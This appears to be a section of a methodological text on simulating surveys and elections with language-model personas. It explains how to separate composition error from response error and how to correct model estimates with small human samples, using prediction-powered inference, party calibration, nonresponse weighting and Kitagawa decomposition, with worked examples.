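On average, EXAONE's estimates for these cells were 7.5 points away from the answers of real 19-year-olds and 12.9 points away from those of respondents aged 10 to 18. The personas resembled the 19-year-olds they described more closely than the 10-to-18-year-olds they were supposed to represent, though the exact figures are uncertain because the survey included only 75 people aged 19.

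Weighting can sometimes correct an error like this if the cells are made finer, as when the first section split a cell into progressives and conservatives. Finer cells wouldn't help here because the collection has no 14-year-olds to weight, and reweighting could only make the 19-year-olds count for more. A researcher would have to create younger personas or interview younger people.

Age explains only part of the error in these cells. When Kim and Cho compared the personas only with real 19-year-olds, the error across eight questions fell from 22.7 to 12.6 points for Gemini and from 16.1 to 11.9 for EXAONE. Most of the remaining error came from the models themselves, and the rest was noise from the small number of people.

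Excluding the two cells increased the corrected EXAONE panel's lead over MRP with 50 people from 1.6 to 2.5 points, enough to count as a win. But Kim made this comparison after discovering the mismatch, and the panel did not win against the stronger MRP.

Simulated elections can have the same gap. South Koreans can vote at 18, but Song and Hong note that the collection contains no 18-year-olds. Leaving them out would have a small effect on a national estimate. If they were 1% of the electorate and their support for a candidate differed by 30 points from everyone else's, the total would shift by 0.3 points. An estimate for first-time voters could be much further off, because many of them would be missing. A researcher can find such gaps before generating any answers by comparing the ages in a persona collection with those of the electorate.

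## Correcting model answers with a small human sample

In the Korean tournament, Kim measured the personas' error in some age bands and subtracted it from their answers in another. This is an example of rectification, which means measuring a model's error on a small human sample and removing it from the model's estimate. The best-known form is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name. Because rectification uses real people's answers, it can remove response error, which census weights can't.

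### How prediction-powered inference works

The method requires a large set of profiles that represents the population, such as census-matched personas, and a small sample of real people. The language model answers for every profile and for a simulated copy of each person in the sample, whose own answers are then compared with the model's. The corrected estimate is the model's average over all the profiles plus the average gap in the sample (human minus model).

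Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, use a version in which a number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model's answers count:

estimate = (1/N) Σ λmᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − λmⱼ)

The first sum runs over the N profiles and the second over the n people. The model's answer is m and the person's own is y, where 1 means a vote for the candidate and 0 means any other vote.

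In the first section's example, true support was 40% in one half of the population and 60% in the other, but the personas gave 55% and 75%. Suppose the human sample represents the population and is large enough that sampling error is negligible. Support is then 50% among the people sampled and 65% among their copies. With λ at 1, the estimate is 65 + (50 − 65), or 50%. Comparing people with their copies also shows a 15-point gap within each group, and subtracting it from the personas' figures gives the true 40% and 60%.

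The same formula, rearranged, shows where the correction comes from:

estimate = average of y in the sample + λ × (average of m over the profiles − average of m in the sample)

The first term is an ordinary poll result. If the people and the profiles come from the same population, the difference in brackets is zero on average, whatever λ is and however large the model's lean. The human answers alone therefore remove the bias. The personas can only make the estimate more precise, by adjusting for chance imbalances in the sample. If the sample includes too many people whom the model expects to support the candidate, the bracket is negative and lowers the estimate.

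### How much precision the personas add

When the profiles and the people are separate samples, the variance of the estimate is

variance = λ² Var(m)/N + Var(y − λm)/n

Generating more personas can make the first term arbitrarily small. The second term shrinks only if the researcher polls more people or the model predicts individual answers better. When N is very large, the best λ is Cov(y, m)/Var(m), which makes the variance 1 − r² times that of the human poll alone, where r is the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated copies.

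Suppose a researcher interviews 500 people in a close race, the copies' votes vary as much as the people's, and r is 0.4. The best λ is then also 0.4, and the estimate is as precise as a poll of 595 people. With λ at 1, it would be only as precise as a poll of 417, which is worse than ignoring the personas. The personas help at λ = 1 only if r is above 0.5.

Copies that include party might raise r to 0.8, which would make a sample of 500 people as precise as one of almost 1,400. But weighting the human sample by party would bring much of the same gain without a language model.

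Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on one question about diet, one about living standards and one about whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The diet survey had about 8,500 participants, and the other two questions had 691 and 643. The researchers treated the full human results as the truth and used 100 of the human answers for the correction. They tested four models, GPT-4o mini and three small open ones.

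They compared two kinds of prompt with two kinds of fine-tuning (further training, here on survey answers). The table shows the average error across the three questions, as a percentage of the true average answer.

| How the model produced its answers | Uncorrected | Corrected, λ = 1 | Corrected, λ chosen from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the person's traits | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% |
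| Prompt with a persona based on past answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier answers from the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuning on other survey questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% |

The corrected estimates were much better than the uncorrected answers, but only slightly better than a simple average of the 100 human answers. The λ chosen from the data averaged 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the human answers. The largest gain was on the diet question, where persona prompts made 100 human answers as informative as 114. On the Supreme Court question, the gain was never worth more than about three extra people. With λ set to 1, the corrected estimates were on average much less precise than the human answers alone.

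*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a South Korean survey from May 2020, in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 18 false and 18 true claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. The researchers used 74 respondents as a pilot sample and simulated the other 1,392. Real ratings averaged 2.04 for false claims and 3.13 for true ones.

Four ways of prompting gave averages from 1.77 to 2.06 for the false claims and from 2.98 to 3.45 for the true ones. After correction, the averages were 2.11 or 2.12 for the false claims and 3.07 to 3.09 for the true ones. Because the corrected averages barely depend on the prompt, most of the information in them must come from the 74 people in the pilot. The correction greatly improved the worst prompt's averages. But the best prompt's averages were already almost exactly right, at 2.02 and 3.13, and the correction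 moved them to 2.11 and 3.07 because the pilot's sampling error was larger than the prompt's error.

A correction that doesn't work can also look accurate because it uses the human sample. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, withdrew an earlier version of their method after finding that the term for the model's error cancelled out of the formula. Its estimates had looked accurate because they were close to the average of the human sample. A fair test of any correction should therefore compare it with the human sample alone.

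### Human answers for training or for correction

A researcher can also use human answers to fine-tune the model, but the same answers can't then measure its error. If the model has memorised them, its simulated answers for those people match the real ones exactly, so the measured error is zero and the correction changes nothing. In the Korean survey, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned one version of a model on the pilot, and it rated the false claims at 1.57. Correcting it with the same pilot raised the figure only to 1.58, still far from 2.04.

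Krsteski and colleagues looked for the best way to divide 1,000 human answers on the diet question between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when 200 went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction. Using a larger share for fine-tuning increased precision but also increased bias, and the results varied more from run to run. The best split may differ for votes, which they did not test.

### One national correction or one for each group

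The 15-point correction worked for both groups in the example because the model had the same error in each. When the errors differ, a single correction has the same weakness as the logit shift. If the personas correctly give 40% in the first group but give 90% instead of 60% in the second, subtracting the national gap of 15 points gives 25% and 75%. The total is right, but both groups are wrong by 15 points.

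Real models can have either pattern, even on the same question. Tigre and Souto compared three models' ratings of the Democratic Party, on a scale from 0 to 100, with those of respondents to the 2016 American National Election Studies. The table gives each model's error by party, and the error that would remain after a single correction that makes the overall average right, assuming the three groups are the same size.

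| Model | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Remaining errors, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +16.9 | +16.5 | −2.7 | +6.7, +6.3, −12.9 |
| GPT-4 | +10.8 | +14.4 | +11.3 | −1.4, +2.2, −0.9 |
| Falcon-40B | −18.3 | −2.9 | +3.0 | −12.2, +3.2, +9.1 |

Applying a single correction to every group would nearly fix GPT-4's ratings of the party, which were too warm across all groups. The same procedure would triple Falcon's error among Republicans. All three models are old, but a researcher with a new model still could not tell whether a single correction would work without human answers from each group.

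Krsteski and colleagues found that a single correction on the diet question reduced the error in six of the seven groups they report. The error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

Correcting each party separately avoids the problem for parties. Bang and colleagues, whose personas with stable political quirks were described earlier, compared several corrections on ordinary personas that included demographics, party and ideology. Their national calibration shifts the personas' answers to each question along the scale until the totals match those of a human sample. Their party calibration does the same separately for Democrats, independents and Republicans. They also tried reweighting the personas before calibrating, using weights that matched the totals of human answers rather than census shares. These weights therefore used more relevant information than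 demographic weights would.

The table shows the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, divided by the real difference. A value of 1 is ideal.

| Survey and model | Uncorrected | National calibration | Reweighting and national calibration | Party calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 1.56 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.02 |
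| Federal spending survey, Qwen | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.10 |
| Federal spending survey, Gemma | 1.76 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.09 |

National calibration left most of the exaggeration in place in three of the four cases, and adding reweighting did not help. Party calibration necessarily removed the exaggeration because it forces each party's totals to match the human ones. The figures in the last column are about as close to 1 as those from a second sample of real people would be. They are somewhat too favorable because the human totals came from the other half of the same survey.

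Correcting each cell separately is unreliable when the human sample has few people per cell. With 50 people in a cell, the measured gap between human and model answers has a standard error of about 7 points, or more if the model predicts individuals badly. The audit of the Korean persona collection used 204 cells. A human sample of 1,000 would put about five people in each, raising the standard error to about 22 points, so the corrections would often add more error than they removed.

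Researchers can use partial pooling for the corrections, as they can for opinion itself, by estimating each cell's correction as a weighted average of the cell's own gap and the national gap. Suppose the true gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points across cells, and the differences between people and their copies have a variance of 0.25. By the first section's formula, the weight on a cell's own gap is then 5/(5 + 25), or 17%, for a cell with five people, and 80% for a cell with 100.

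### What a corrected average leaves unchanged

Rectification adjusts an estimate but does not change the simulated ballots behind it. If 65% of personas vote for a candidate and the researcher subtracts 15 points, the data file still records 65% of personas voting for that candidate. Anyone who uses the file for another purpose, such as studying which voters might switch, is working with the original errors.

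Choi and colleagues checked two such uses. They first measured how well each respondent told true claims from false ones, then compared how this ability related to 12 traits among people and among their copies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the four prompting methods scored between 0.51 and 0.80, and the best fine-tuned model scored 0.85. For conservatives alone, the fine-tuned model scored 0.40, but the sample included just 215 conservatives and the 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.65, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Prediction-powered inference, as they applied it, produces one average per question and can't correct these relationships.

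The copies also predicted individuals poorly. Even for the best model, people's ability to tell true claims from false ones had a correlation of 0.37 with their copies' ability. By the formula above, predictions of that quality would make a sample of 100 people as precise as a sample of at most about 116.

Calibrating by party doesn't repair the relationships between opinions either. In another of Bang and colleagues' surveys, the correlations among the personas' answers still differed from the human ones after party calibration, with an error of 1.65 for Qwen and 2.64 for Gemma, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people. The calibration can move a party's answers up or down the scale, but it uses no information about which Republicans favour more spending on veterans and less on roads.

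A simulation with the right average may also react wrongly to events. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people read a news-style text on an issue such as crime or health care and then gave their views on federal spending. Reading about an issue shifted real people's answers on it by 0.10 standard deviations, but shifted the Qwen personas' answers by 0.64, or by 0.69 after calibration to the group that read no text. A campaign that corrected its personas against today's polls and then tested a new message on them could greatly overestimate the message's effect.

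### Weighting the human sample

Tigre and Souto point out that prediction-powered inference depends on the human sample being representative of the population, and low response rates make that unlikely unless the sample is weighted.

The earlier notation shows what goes wrong. Let p be a cell's share of the population and q its share of the human sample. Let y be true support in the cell and m the personas' support. If the profiles match the census and people within each cell respond at random, the expected error of the corrected estimate is

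error = Σ(q − p)(y − λm)

This is again a composition error, this time in the human sample. Suppose 80% of the sample comes from the first group and 20% from the second, although the groups are equal in size. In the original example, with personas at 55% and 75%, the error is −6 points if λ is 0, as in the unweighted poll, and −3 points if λ is 0.5. It vanishes if λ is 1, because the gap between personas and people is the same in both groups, so the sample's composition doesn't affect the estimate of that gap. The small values of λ that Krsteski and colleagues obtained would leave most of the error.

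When the gaps differ, even λ = 1 does not remove the error. With personas at 40% and 90%, the lopsided sample gives an average gap of 6 points instead of 15, and the corrected estimate is 59%. Weighting the human sample to the census makes q equal to p and removes the error in all of these cases. Poststratification now helps because the weights apply to real answers.

But nonresponse can still bias the weighted sample, as it can any human poll. Suppose the candidate's supporters are less willing to respond, so the sample records support of 35% and 55% in the two groups instead of the true 40% and 60%. The researcher measures a 20-point gap between personas and people in each group and adjusts the personas to 35% and 55%. The estimate is then 5 points too low, even though the personas match the census and the human sample is weighted perfectly.

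Tigre and Souto, who call composition error "wrong WHO" and response error "wrong WHAT", combine rectification with weights for nonresponse. If everyone on the list of invited people counts equally, their estimate is

estimate = (1/M) Σ [gᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − gᵢ)]

The sum runs over all M people the pollster invited. For each person, g is a statistical model's prediction of their answer, based on their traits and the language model's answer. R is 1 for people who responded and 0 for the rest, and π is the estimated probability of responding. A person who didn't respond contributes only the prediction. If someone with a 10% chance of responding does respond, the prediction's error is multiplied by ten to account for similar people who didn't.

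This estimator is correct on average if either the response probabilities or the predictions are right, even when the other is wrong. Its margins of error are less reliable. In simulations where only the predictions were right, the 95% intervals contained the true value 88% to 94% of the time.

The method needs a record of everyone invited, including those who refused. A pollster who calls a list of telephone numbers may have one. The Xbox poll had none because it invited nobody, and a researcher who buys answers from a volunteer panel may not learn who declined. The method also assumes ignorability, meaning that among people with the same traits and the same model prediction, whether someone responds is unrelated to how they would answer.

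To see what happens when that assumption fails, Tigre and Souto treated 2,286 respondents to the 2016 American National Election Studies as the whole population and hid some of their ratings of the two parties. They did this 1,000 times for each pattern of nonresponse. Without correction, the language model's average rating was off by 12.1 points for the Democratic Party and 13.5 points for the Republican Party.

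| Who had their answers hidden | Average error, Democratic Party | Average error, Republican Party | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depended mildly on known traits | 0.01 | 0.01 | 96% for both |
| Depended strongly on known traits | 0.00 | −0.03 | 95% and 96% |
| Depended on the rating itself | 5.3 | 5.7 | 0% and 0.4% |

The correction removed practically all of the model's error when nonresponse depended only on known traits. When nonresponse depended on the ratings, more than 40% of the error remained, and the intervals almost never contained the true value. Tigre and Souto knew which case they were in because they had hidden the answers themselves, but a pollster can't tell. For example, correcting personas with the unweighted answers of the 2024 Cooperative Election Study would have reproduced that survey's shortage of Trump voters in the personas.

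## Tests that separate composition error from response error

When a simulated election misses the real result, the researcher has to decide whether to change the mix of personas or the votes the language model gives them. Six tests can help. Some use only the simulation's output, while others need a human survey or official results. The test results depend on how the researcher defines the cells, because finer cells can turn response error into composition error.

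### Weight the personas and see what changes

The simplest test uses each persona's cell and vote, the census shares and an official result. The researcher calculates the estimate twice, first weighting each cell by its share of the personas and then by its census share. The difference between the two estimates is the composition error in those cells. The remaining gap between the census-weighted estimate and the official result is response error.

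Tigre and Souto ran a version of this test on a sample with a badly wrong composition. They used all of Falcon-40B's copies of respondents to the 2016 American National Election Studies to estimate how young Democrats rate the Democratic Party. The estimate was off by 33.1 points, and weighting the copies to resemble young Democrats reduced the error to 21.6 points. For older Republicans' rating of the Republican Party, weighting reduced the error from 28.8 points to 14.5. Weighting helped in both cases, but at least half the error remained.

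If a persona collection already closely matches the census, reweighting it to the census can change the result only slightly, however the personas vote. The test then shows that census weights can't fix the error, but it doesn't explain the error that remains, which could come from too many progressives within cells or from wrong votes. A change in the total error also doesn't show whether the weights are right, since correct turnout weights made three of Kang's runs less accurate.

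### Exchange compositions and answers

A researcher who has a human survey with the same question can combine the composition of one sample with the answers from the other. Suppose two groups are the same size in the human survey, and 40% of the first and 60% of the second support a candidate. In the synthetic survey, 70% of the personas are in the first group, and support is 50% in the first group and 90% in the second. The table gives the estimate for each combination.

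| | Human answers | Synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human composition | 50% | 70% |
| Synthetic composition | 46% | 62% |

The synthetic survey's estimate is 12 points higher than the human survey's. Switching from the human to the synthetic composition lowers the estimate by 4 points with human answers and by 8 with synthetic answers, or 6 on average. Switching from human to synthetic answers raises it by 20 points with the human composition and by 16 with the synthetic composition, or 18 on average. The two averages, −6 and +18, add up to the 12-point gap.

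The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955 to compare rates, such as death rates, between populations. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula. With p and y for the human survey's cell shares and averages, and q and m for the synthetic ones, it is

Σqm − Σpy = Σ(q − p)(m + y)/2 + Σ(m − y)(q + p)/2

The first sum is the composition part and the second is the response part. In the example, the composition part is 0.2 × 45 − 0.2 × 75, or −6 points, and the response part is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30, or 18 points.

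Averaging makes the result the same whichever sample the researcher starts from. But weighting the personas to the human composition gives 70%, so poststratification would leave an error of 20 points, not the 18 that averaging attributes to answers. Kitagawa also had a three-part version that reports the interaction between composition and answers separately. Here it gives −4 points for composition, +20 for answers and −4 for the interaction. To show how much error weighting would leave, a researcher should report the 20-point answer component.

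Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the calculation needs only shares and averages. A firm could publish those figures without releasing individual answers. But every cell must contain both people and personas, since an empty cell has no average to exchange.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the method to any number of traits and populations. It also explains how the results differ from those of a regression. Race may strongly predict who is poor, yet a change in racial composition may explain little of a change in the poverty rate. Similarly, party strongly predicts votes but causes no composition error if the personas have the right party shares.

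The method can't detect errors in the human survey. If Trump voters in some cells avoided the survey, an accurate simulation would appear to have a response error.

### Keep the personas and change the model

One test needs no human answers. Two language models vote as the same personas, and the researcher applies the same census weights to both sets of votes. Any difference between the estimates, beyond random variation in the answers, is a difference in response error. At least one of the models has a response error of at least half that difference. Qwen3 and EXAONE were 19.7 points apart on the 2025 Korean election, so at least one of them was wrong by almost 10 points, regardless of which benchmark is right for a two-candidate race.

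Agreement between models is much weaker evidence, because different models can make the same error. *Answering the persona, not the person* compared Gemini and GPT-5-mini with human answers to the same survey questions. The results, measured in standard deviations of the human answers, include both patterns.

| Question | Gemini's error | GPT-5-mini's error |
|---|---|---|
| Government should reduce income differences | +0.48 | +0.47 |
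| Most people can be trusted | −0.56 | +0.49 |
| Immigrants make the country a better place | −0.27 | +0.73 |

Comparing the two models would reveal the problem for the questions on trust and immigration, but not for the question on income differences, where both models overstated support by nearly the same amount.

Researchers should compare the models' estimates as well as their rankings of groups. In all three models that Tigre and Souto examined, Democrats gave the Democratic Party the highest ratings and Republicans gave it the lowest. But GPT-3.5 overstated Democrats' rating of their own party, and Falcon-40B understated it.

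A related experiment keeps the model the same and changes each persona's demographic profile. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), Wang, Shan and Ku gave language models a survey respondent's demographic profile and eight of their earlier answers, then asked for the respondent's answers to other questions. In one condition, they replaced the profile with that of a randomly chosen person. The differences between groups mainly followed the profile in the prompt, even though the earlier answers came from someone else. A simulation can therefore reproduce a familiar difference between groups by responding to the profile, so reproducing that difference is weak evidence that the simulation represents the people in those groups.

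### Compare signed errors cell by cell

Opposite errors can cancel out in a total, so a researcher with human answers for each cell should record whether the simulation is too high or too low in each one. The response error, Σp(m − y), is the weighted average of these signed errors. Ignoring the signs gives their average size, Σp|m − y|. If the simulation is 12 points too high for half the electorate and 10 points too low for the other half, the response error is only 1 point, but the average size is 11 points.

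In Kang's simulation of the 2022 local elections with EXAONE, the People Power Party won 12 provinces and the Democratic Party won five, the same totals as in the real elections. But the simulation had the wrong winner in two provinces, and these errors cancelled out in the totals because one favored each party. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) cites earlier research in which simulated votes overstated differences by gender, ethnicity, age and education even when overall accuracy improved.

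Small human samples make the average size of a simulation's errors look too large. With 50 people in a cell, even a perfect simulation would appear wrong by 5 or 6 points on average. Bang and colleagues allow for this by also calculating their error measures between two samples of real people, which gives the lowest error a simulation can be expected to reach.

Larger cells give clearer results. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) compared GPT-4o's simulated presidential approval with real answers by date, region and whether people shared the president's party. The typical cell had more than 500 real respondents, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. The data cover both Biden and Trump, so this grouping can help distinguish a lean towards Democrats from a lean towards whichever party holds the presidency.

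Signed errors show where a simulation is wrong, but not why. If simulated young men in one province are 15 points too progressive, the researcher can divide that cell by party and repeat the comparison. If the errors within each party are close to zero, the cell has the wrong mix of parties, and weights can correct it.

### Ask whether any weights could reach the true total

If the official result is outside the range of the cell estimates, no set of weights can reproduce it, so the simulation must have response error. If the result is inside the range, some set of weights will reproduce it, but those weights may not match the real electorate.

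Suppose two equal groups really support a candidate at 40% and 60%, for a total of 50%. A language model gives 30% and 90%, so the census-weighted estimate is 60%. Giving the first group two thirds of the weight and the second one third produces

2/3 × 30% + 1/3 × 90% = 50%

The total is now correct, but the weights are wrong because the two groups are actually the same size. The estimates for the groups are also wrong, by −10 and +30 points. The false weights add a composition error of −10 points, which cancels the response error of +10.

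The same weights can distort a correct estimate. Suppose support for a tax is 20% in the first group and 80% in the second, and the model gets both figures right. Census weights give the true total of 50%, while the weights fitted to the vote give 40%. A researcher can check for this error by applying the fitted weights to a second question with a known answer.

Researchers should also report how many equally weighted personas would give the same precision. This effective sample size is

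n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each persona's weight. It measures only the precision lost through uneven weights, unlike the effective sample sizes that Chooi calculated for the Cooperative Election Study, which included the effect of bias. For the million Korean personas that Song and Hong weighted to the April 2026 register, it is about 998,000.

A very low effective sample size means that the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted personas. Tigre and Souto consider anything above 10% of the original sample adequate and advise against using the synthetic sample below 1%. But the weights can be wrong even when the effective sample size is high. With 500 personas in each group, the false weights in the example leave an effective sample of 900 out of 1,000.

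The effective sample size can also look adequate for a whole sample when one group has too few personas. In the 2017 Korean simulation, raising Ahn Cheol-soo to his real vote share with the most even weights possible would leave an effective sample of about 875 of the 5,000 agents, or 17%. That passes the 10% threshold, but only about 45 agents would represent all of Ahn's voters. Studies should therefore report the number of personas in each important group alongside the effective sample size.

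Limits on the weights make false solutions harder to find. Korean polling rules, as Song and Hong describe them, allow weighting ratios of 0.7 to 1.5 for sex, age group and region. The example's ratios are 1.33 and 0.67, so the second is slightly below the minimum. A stricter version of the test keeps every census share fixed and varies the weights only by party or ideology. If no such weights can reproduce the official result, changing the political mix alone can't correct the error.

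### Score corrections on other elections

A correction fitted to one election usually looks good on that election, so a fairer test is to fit it to several elections and then score it, unchanged, on others. This requires official results and stored persona votes for all of them. The researcher compares the corrected simulation's error with the errors of the uncorrected simulation and of a simple forecast, such as one that repeats the previous election's result.

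A test of a correction should hold out whole elections, not just provinces. Suppose a model overstates the progressive vote by 10 points in every province at one election, then understates it by 10 points in every province at the next. A correction fitted to 16 provinces at the first election would remove the error in a seventeenth, but at the second election it would double the error to 20 points.

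At least one of the test elections should take place after the model's training data ends, but developers don't always disclose that date. Of the models that produced synthetic answers in Kim's tournament, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2025, but K-EXAONE's was undisclosed. A researcher could therefore test Gemini on a later event but couldn't be sure which events were new to K-EXAONE. Freezing a forecast before the vote, as Verasight did for the Senate races, avoids this problem.

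A correction can improve forecasts of later elections without addressing the cause of the error. Even incorrect weights can keep improving forecasts as long as the model's error stays the same.

### A crossed design

Many studies change several parts of a simulation at once. Kang's two prompts, for instance, differed both in their instructions about balance and in whether they gave the agent's ideology. A crossed design changes one part at a time and records the estimate for every combination. It would compare three sets of personas: unweighted, weighted on demographics alone, and weighted on demographics and politics. It would test each set with at least two language models, using both raw answers and answers corrected with a human sample. The human sample alone would be the baseline.

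The personas' descriptions should stay the same across all the tests. If a researcher adds party to the prompt and the weights at the same time, both the simulated votes and the electorate's composition change. With fixed descriptions, the researcher needs new simulated votes only when changing the model and can reuse stored answers for the other comparisons.

Bang and colleagues ran part of such a design with two open models. After calibration by party, reweighting hardly changed either model's error in the correlations between opinions.

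An invented example shows why the full design is useful. Half of an electorate are women, 60% of women and 40% of men are progressive, and everyone else is conservative. A candidate has the support of 90% of progressives and 10% of conservatives, so true support is 50%. The persona collection has too many women (60%) and too many progressives (70% of women and 50% of men).

In Model A, 90% of progressives and 20% of conservatives vote for the candidate, compared with 80% and 10% in Model B. The corrected answers use a large human sample to restore the true figures for progressives and conservatives.

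| Weights | Model A, raw | Model B, raw | Either model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 53.4% | 59.6% |
| Sex | 62% | 52% | 58% |
| Sex and ideology | 55% | 45% | 50% |

Model B looks accurate with census weights because its low support among progressives offsets the surplus of progressive personas. Weighting on ideology removes the surplus and exposes the error in the model's votes. Correcting the answers but not the ideological mix leaves the estimate 8 points too high.

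A researcher can test whether census poststratification corrects political bias by comparing the raw estimates in the first two rows, separately for each model. In this example, the wrong mix of personas adds 8.4 points to each model's estimate, and census weighting removes 1.4 of them. Weighting on ideology removes the other 7, but each estimate is still 5 points from the truth because of errors in the votes the model simulates.
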